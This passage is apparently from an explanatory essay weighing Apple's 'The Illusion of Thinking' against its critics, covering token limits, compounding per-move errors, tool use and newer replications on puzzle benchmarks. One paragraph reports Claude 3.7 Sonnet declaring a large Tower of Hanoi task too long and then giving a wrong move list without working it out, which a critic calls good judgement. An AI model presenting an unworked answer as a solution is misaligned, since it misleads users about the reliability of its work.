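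In response to this objection, Shojaee and colleagues repeated the test for the revised version with Checker Jumping, whose solution is less familiar, and again found no meaningful improvement. They are wrong to describe this test too as requiring only execution, because the pseudocode for Checker Jumping is a search with backtracking. It tries a legal move, continues from there, and goes back to try another if it reaches a dead end. Since the pseudocode doesn't identify the correct move, a model following it still has to explore the possibilities and remember the positions it must return to, which is much the same work as solving the puzzle without help.

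The team could have supplied a direct recipe. Each colour has at most one legal move at any time, so a solution is just the order in which the colours move. With four checkers of each colour, red moves once, blue twice, red three times, blue four times, red four times, blue four times, red three times, blue twice and red once, for a total of 24 moves. The same pattern works for any number of checkers. If models had failed with those instructions, the second test would have supported the team's conclusion much better.

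### What Apple's researchers concluded

Shojaee and colleagues write that the models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds". They also write, more cautiously, that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers". The cautious claim fits the evidence better, because the experiments found a limit for a handful of models on four puzzles, and that limit may not apply to the whole approach.

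"The Illusion of Thinking" lists two limitations besides its narrow range of puzzles. The researchers could use some of the models only through the developers' online services, so they could not examine what happened inside those models. They also relied on simulators, which work only if a program can check every step of the reasoning perfectly, and that is seldom possible outside puzzles of this kind.

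Two of the researchers, Mirzadeh and Farajtabar, went further in *Beyond Benchmarks*, a talk at NeurIPS in December 2025. They listed what they regard as true reasoning: solving novel problems, breaking them into steps, generalising to new contexts, recombining partial results and generating new hypotheses. They said that current systems largely lack these abilities. By then, reasoning models had won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a result Quanta Magazine contrasted with Apple's critique. Olympiad problems are new each year and take many steps to solve. The failures of early 2025 models on the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing can't support such a broad claim about later models.

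## Did the models fail to reason, or was the test at fault?

A small chance of error on each move explains fairly well why reasoning models began to fail the Tower of Hanoi at seven or eight disks. Output limits can't explain it, because the answers would have fitted within them many times over. The largest River Crossing puzzles had no solution, so failures on them aren't evidence of poor reasoning. But models also failed a solvable River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves, and neither output limits nor an accumulation of small errors explains that.

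### Did the models run out of space?

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), the corrected version of the comment that began as a joke, estimates that one Tower of Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, so a full list of moves for N disks takes about 10 × (2^N − 1) tokens. Twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens, which is within the 64,000-token limit, but thirteen need about 82,000. No model could therefore have given a complete answer to the June paper's puzzles with more than twelve disks.

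The eight-disk solution takes only about 2,550 tokens, so a model could write it out some 25 times before reaching the token limit. Lawsen and Claude had earlier calculated that the largest solvable puzzle had six or seven disks, close to where the models' accuracy collapsed. They assumed that a model rewrites the whole list of moves at every step. Commenters pointed out that models don't do this, and Lawsen now concedes that the collapse comes "well before these theoretical limits".

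His revised argument is that models choose to stop. He cites a replication by Lisan al Gaib in which a model broke off its list of moves "to avoid making this too long". Lawrence Chan saw something similar when he repeated the test. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task would take too many tokens, gave the correct method, and then produced a wrong list without working through it. Chan thinks this explains why the models used fewer thinking tokens on larger puzzles, and he regards it as good judgement. He suggests that training had rewarded them for solving maths problems and writing code, but hardly ever for carrying out hundreds of steps by hand.

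Shojaee and colleagues reply that the collapse starts at seven or eight disks, and that the first wrong move comes early, typically around move 100 of 1,023 with ten disks. This shows that the models did not simply run out of space for the answer. Their reply is weaker against Chan, because a model that has stopped working out the moves will also go wrong early. However, he saw Claude stop working them out only with nine or more disks, and models were already failing with fewer.

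Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, removed the need for long answers by asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. Each new request began from the position the model had reached. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks, and the model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They struggled with as few as four disks, often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

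Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that output limits were not the whole problem and that the models have a genuine weakness in reasoning. The first conclusion is sound, at least for this one model. The second does not follow so easily, because each trial still required every move to be right, and splitting the list of moves into short pieces does not stop small errors from adding up.

### Small errors over many moves

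If a model gets each move right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets n moves in a row right with probability p^n. The table shows what this means for the Tower of Hanoi.

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% accuracy per move | Success at 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% |
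| 12 | 4,095 | practically zero | 2% |

If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, its success rate falls from 73% with five disks to 8% with eight. Each extra disk roughly squares the success rate, because the new solution contains the old one twice. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk attempts, so with a constant error rate per move it would solve about 3% with nine disks. There would then be about a 43% chance that all 25 attempts failed, so Apple's result of zero is unsurprising.

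Lawsen mentions this kind of calculation but objects that it treats models as unable to notice their limits and adapt. That is a fair point about the chain of thought, where a model can catch a mistake before it answers. Catching a mistake in the final list can't help, because Apple's simulator rejected an answer at the first illegal move.

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested a narrower version of the objection, that the random choice of tokens causes the collapse. A model normally draws each token at random, favouring the likelier ones, but at temperature zero it always takes the likeliest. At that setting DeepSeek-R1 collapsed slightly sooner, at eight disks instead of nine. They conclude that random choice is not the main cause.

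But temperature zero removes only the random sampling. If the most likely token is wrong, the model will output it every time, so it still has an error rate. There is also only one eight-disk puzzle, and repeated runs at temperature zero should give nearly the same answer, so the collapse at eight disks may be little more than one failed attempt.

The early first errors also fit a constant error rate. At 99% accuracy per move, half of all long attempts contain an error by move 69. The typical first errors Apple reported with eight and ten disks correspond to roughly 98% to 99.5% accuracy per move.

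Their comparison between ten and twelve disks is harder to explain. If models went wrong sooner with twelve disks in typical attempts, not just a few, they must have been less accurate per move on the larger puzzle. That could be because they had stopped working out the moves, as Chan saw Claude do. Apple's team could check this by reading the chains of thought from those attempts.

Their best reply is that occasional errors don't explain the failures on short puzzles. A model with 99% accuracy per move would complete the 11 moves of River Crossing with three pairs about 90% of the time, and the 24 moves of Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour about 79% of the time. Models almost always failed both. To fail River Crossing 95% of the time through independent errors, a model would have to get nearly one move in four wrong. It makes little sense to say that a model with that error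 rate knows how to solve the puzzle and is merely careless.

### Following a plan for a long time

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) isolated execution by giving models a task that requires no planning. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the experimenters give the model one word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

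Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without a chain of thought, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns correctly. So a model can fail a long task even when it has a correct plan and can carry out each step.

The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, a set share of which were wrong. The more wrong answers there were, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue a text plausibly will continue an error-filled text with more errors. Larger models were just as susceptible, but Qwen3 models that wrote a chain of thought were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

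In a second test, the researchers gave models many words at once and measured how many they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. GPT-5's result implies an accuracy of about 99.99% per step. If it were equally accurate at the Tower of Hanoi, it would solve the ten-disk puzzle about 90% of the time. That assumption is doubtful, because numbers can be added in any order, while every move in the Tower of Hanoi depends on the exact position of the disks.

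Sinha and colleagues argue that Apple's team mistook failures of execution for failures of reasoning. They say the models must have had the right plan, because the models followed it correctly for many moves. This argument is convincing for the Tower of Hanoi, but it does not apply to River Crossing with three pairs, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong almost at once.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, found much lower limits on puzzles in which a model must keep track of an exact state. Accuracy was 78% at ten steps, 34% at thirty and below 10% at fifty. If the error rate per step had been constant, accuracy would have been 47% at thirty steps and 29% at fifty, so here too errors became more frequent as the task went on. *The Deterministic Horizon* puts the limit at about twenty steps and recommends handing anything longer to a conventional program. Twenty can't be a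 general limit, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi almost every time.

### River Crossing with solvable puzzles

Apple's June paper included river-crossing puzzles that were impossible to solve, because they used a boat for three with six or more pairs. Under the puzzle's rules, a boat for three can take at most five pairs across, while a boat for four can take any number. Lawsen complains that models got zero for recognising that these puzzles were impossible, although he gives no example of a model recognising it.

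In their reply, Shojaee and colleagues write that six or more pairs would need a boat that holds four, which changes the structure of the puzzle and makes it less suitable for testing planning. They removed puzzles of those sizes. They describe the mistake grudgingly, but they are right that it doesn't change their main result, because most of the models' failures began at three pairs.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle, again with ten trials each. With a four-person boat, the model reliably got as many as 100 pairs across, which requires about 200 crossings. It also had little trouble with a two-person boat, the size Apple used for three pairs. It did worst, and used the most tokens, with four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

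The result for 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds. With a four-seat boat, one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, which takes 197 crossings. No actor is ever separated from their own agent, so the rule can't be broken. The model needed to find this routine and repeat it. With five pairs and a three-seat boat, there is no such easy routine, and the model has to search for one of very few safe sequences.

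Still, the experiment weakens both sides' explanations. Gemini got through nearly 200 crossings without an error but failed the Tower of Hanoi at 255 moves, so whether a model fails depends on what it must keep track of at each step as well as on the length of the solution. A newer model's success with a two-person boat suggests that the failures at three pairs were a weakness of particular models, not a limit on the whole approach.

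Chan's findings give Apple some support. Models did much better with three pairs when he called the puzzle "jealous husbands" or "missionaries and cannibals", its more familiar names, instead of using actors and agents. Sometimes a model gave the right answer even though its chain of thought had failed to find one, which suggests that it remembered the solution. Apple's researchers meant this kind of dependence on familiar wording when they wrote about pattern matching. Success on the three-pair puzzle is therefore poor evidence of reasoning.

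Lawsen found a smaller problem in Blocks World. The June prompt asked for the shortest solution, while the simulator accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest solution is much harder in general, so a model that followed the instructions may have wasted effort. The prompt in the revised paper drops that requirement, but the replies to critics don't mention the change.

### Writing a program instead

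Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program in Lua that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 all did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. He admits that he couldn't afford enough trials for a reliable estimate. A bigger problem is that the program is only a few lines long and appears in many textbooks, so a model could write it from memory. The test confirms that the models knew the method, but it can't show whether they could have worked it out.

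Shojaee and colleagues give the same reason for not allowing tools. They compare the models to a student who complains about doing integration by hand in an exam when software could do it instantly. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method. They add that a model can't be trusted to write complex code or coordinate several tools if it can't reliably carry out a sequence of steps.

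Chan replies that people use these models as parts of larger systems. Chatbots such as ChatGPT can run code, so he sees no reason to judge the language model alone. He says he almost certainly couldn't write out 1,023 moves without a mistake either, and would write a program instead. In his view, the kind of intelligence that matters includes noticing when a program would do the job better.

Apple's exam comparison is a good defence of the experiment. Testing what a model can do unaided means taking the tools away, and a memorised program would reveal very little. But the prediction about code is doubtful, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a correct program for a puzzle whose moves it could not list. The comparison also doesn't support a conclusion about reasoning in general, because Apple's marking gives zero both to a student who understands integration but makes an arithmetic slip on page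 nine and to one who doesn't understand integration.

Other researchers have tested models with tools. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), of the drug company Pfizer, accept Apple's data in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* but blame the collapse on the test conditions. The Decoder reported that models solved harder puzzles when the three gave them tools. In *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, Song, Yue and Zhang (2025) let three standard models and their reasoning counterparts use Python and a scratchpad, a place to store intermediate results, on Apple's puzzles. They found that the reasoning models with tools did better than the standard ones at every level of difficulty, whereas Apple's team had found an advantage only on medium-sized puzzles. So at least part of Apple's result depended on making the models work without tools.

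### Nine puzzles and newer models

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) repeated Apple's basic design with mostly newer models and nine puzzles, at five or six levels of difficulty. The puzzles included Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and three of Apple's four. The six models, none of which could use tools, ranged from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Apple had tested, to GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

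Success again fell steeply as difficulty rose, with the largest drop between the third and fourth levels. The newer models generally solved harder levels. GPT-5 Pro succeeded in about 80% of cases overall and Gemini 3 Pro in over 70%. Both stayed reliable on River Crossing at levels where the other four often failed. Almost every model failed at every level of Sudoku, and only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, solved even the easiest puzzle.

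At the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, every model except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 collapsed, including GPT-5 Pro. This result is hard to compare with Apple's because Utsho and colleagues do not state how many disks each level had. They also use "collapse" for any incomplete or unreadable answer, and count a complete but wrong answer as an ordinary failure. A model that stopped because the list of moves was too long would therefore count as having collapsed, which could explain why GPT-5 Pro collapsed here but hardly ever did on the other puzzles.

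Abrupt failure doesn't show whether a model is matching patterns or following an algorithm imperfectly. Utsho and colleagues took the abrupt failures they found as evidence that models rely on brittle rules of thumb, reasoning that a model that truly follows an algorithm should get worse gradually. But a model that applied the right algorithm with a 1% error rate would also fail abruptly, and their own paper notes that the formula p^n leads to a sharp collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. Their evidence better supports a narrower claim, that skill at one puzzle did not carry over reliably to others. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, was the only model to solve Rubik's Cube at the highest level but collapsed early on several other puzzles.

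### Harder problems since 2025

Models have since solved much harder problems than these puzzles. They won Olympiad gold medals in 2025. In May 2026, Quanta Magazine reported, an OpenAI model solved a famous open research problem in one attempt.

These results are hard to reconcile with the "fundamental barriers" that Apple's researchers suspected. No model could have memorised the answer to an open problem, so solving one meets GSM-Symbolic's requirement of a novel goal. If the barrier applied only to the methods of early 2025 and developers have since found a way past it, it was not very fundamental.

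The same results do not show how long a model can work without making a mistake. In its chain of thought, a model can try an idea, find the error and start again, and the finished solution does not show how many ideas failed. In Apple's puzzles, the model could not correct its answer once it had given it. To have even a 50% chance of listing all 4,095 moves for a twelve-disk Tower of Hanoi, a model must get each move right about 99.98% of the time, and each additional disk halves the error rate that gives it the same chance.
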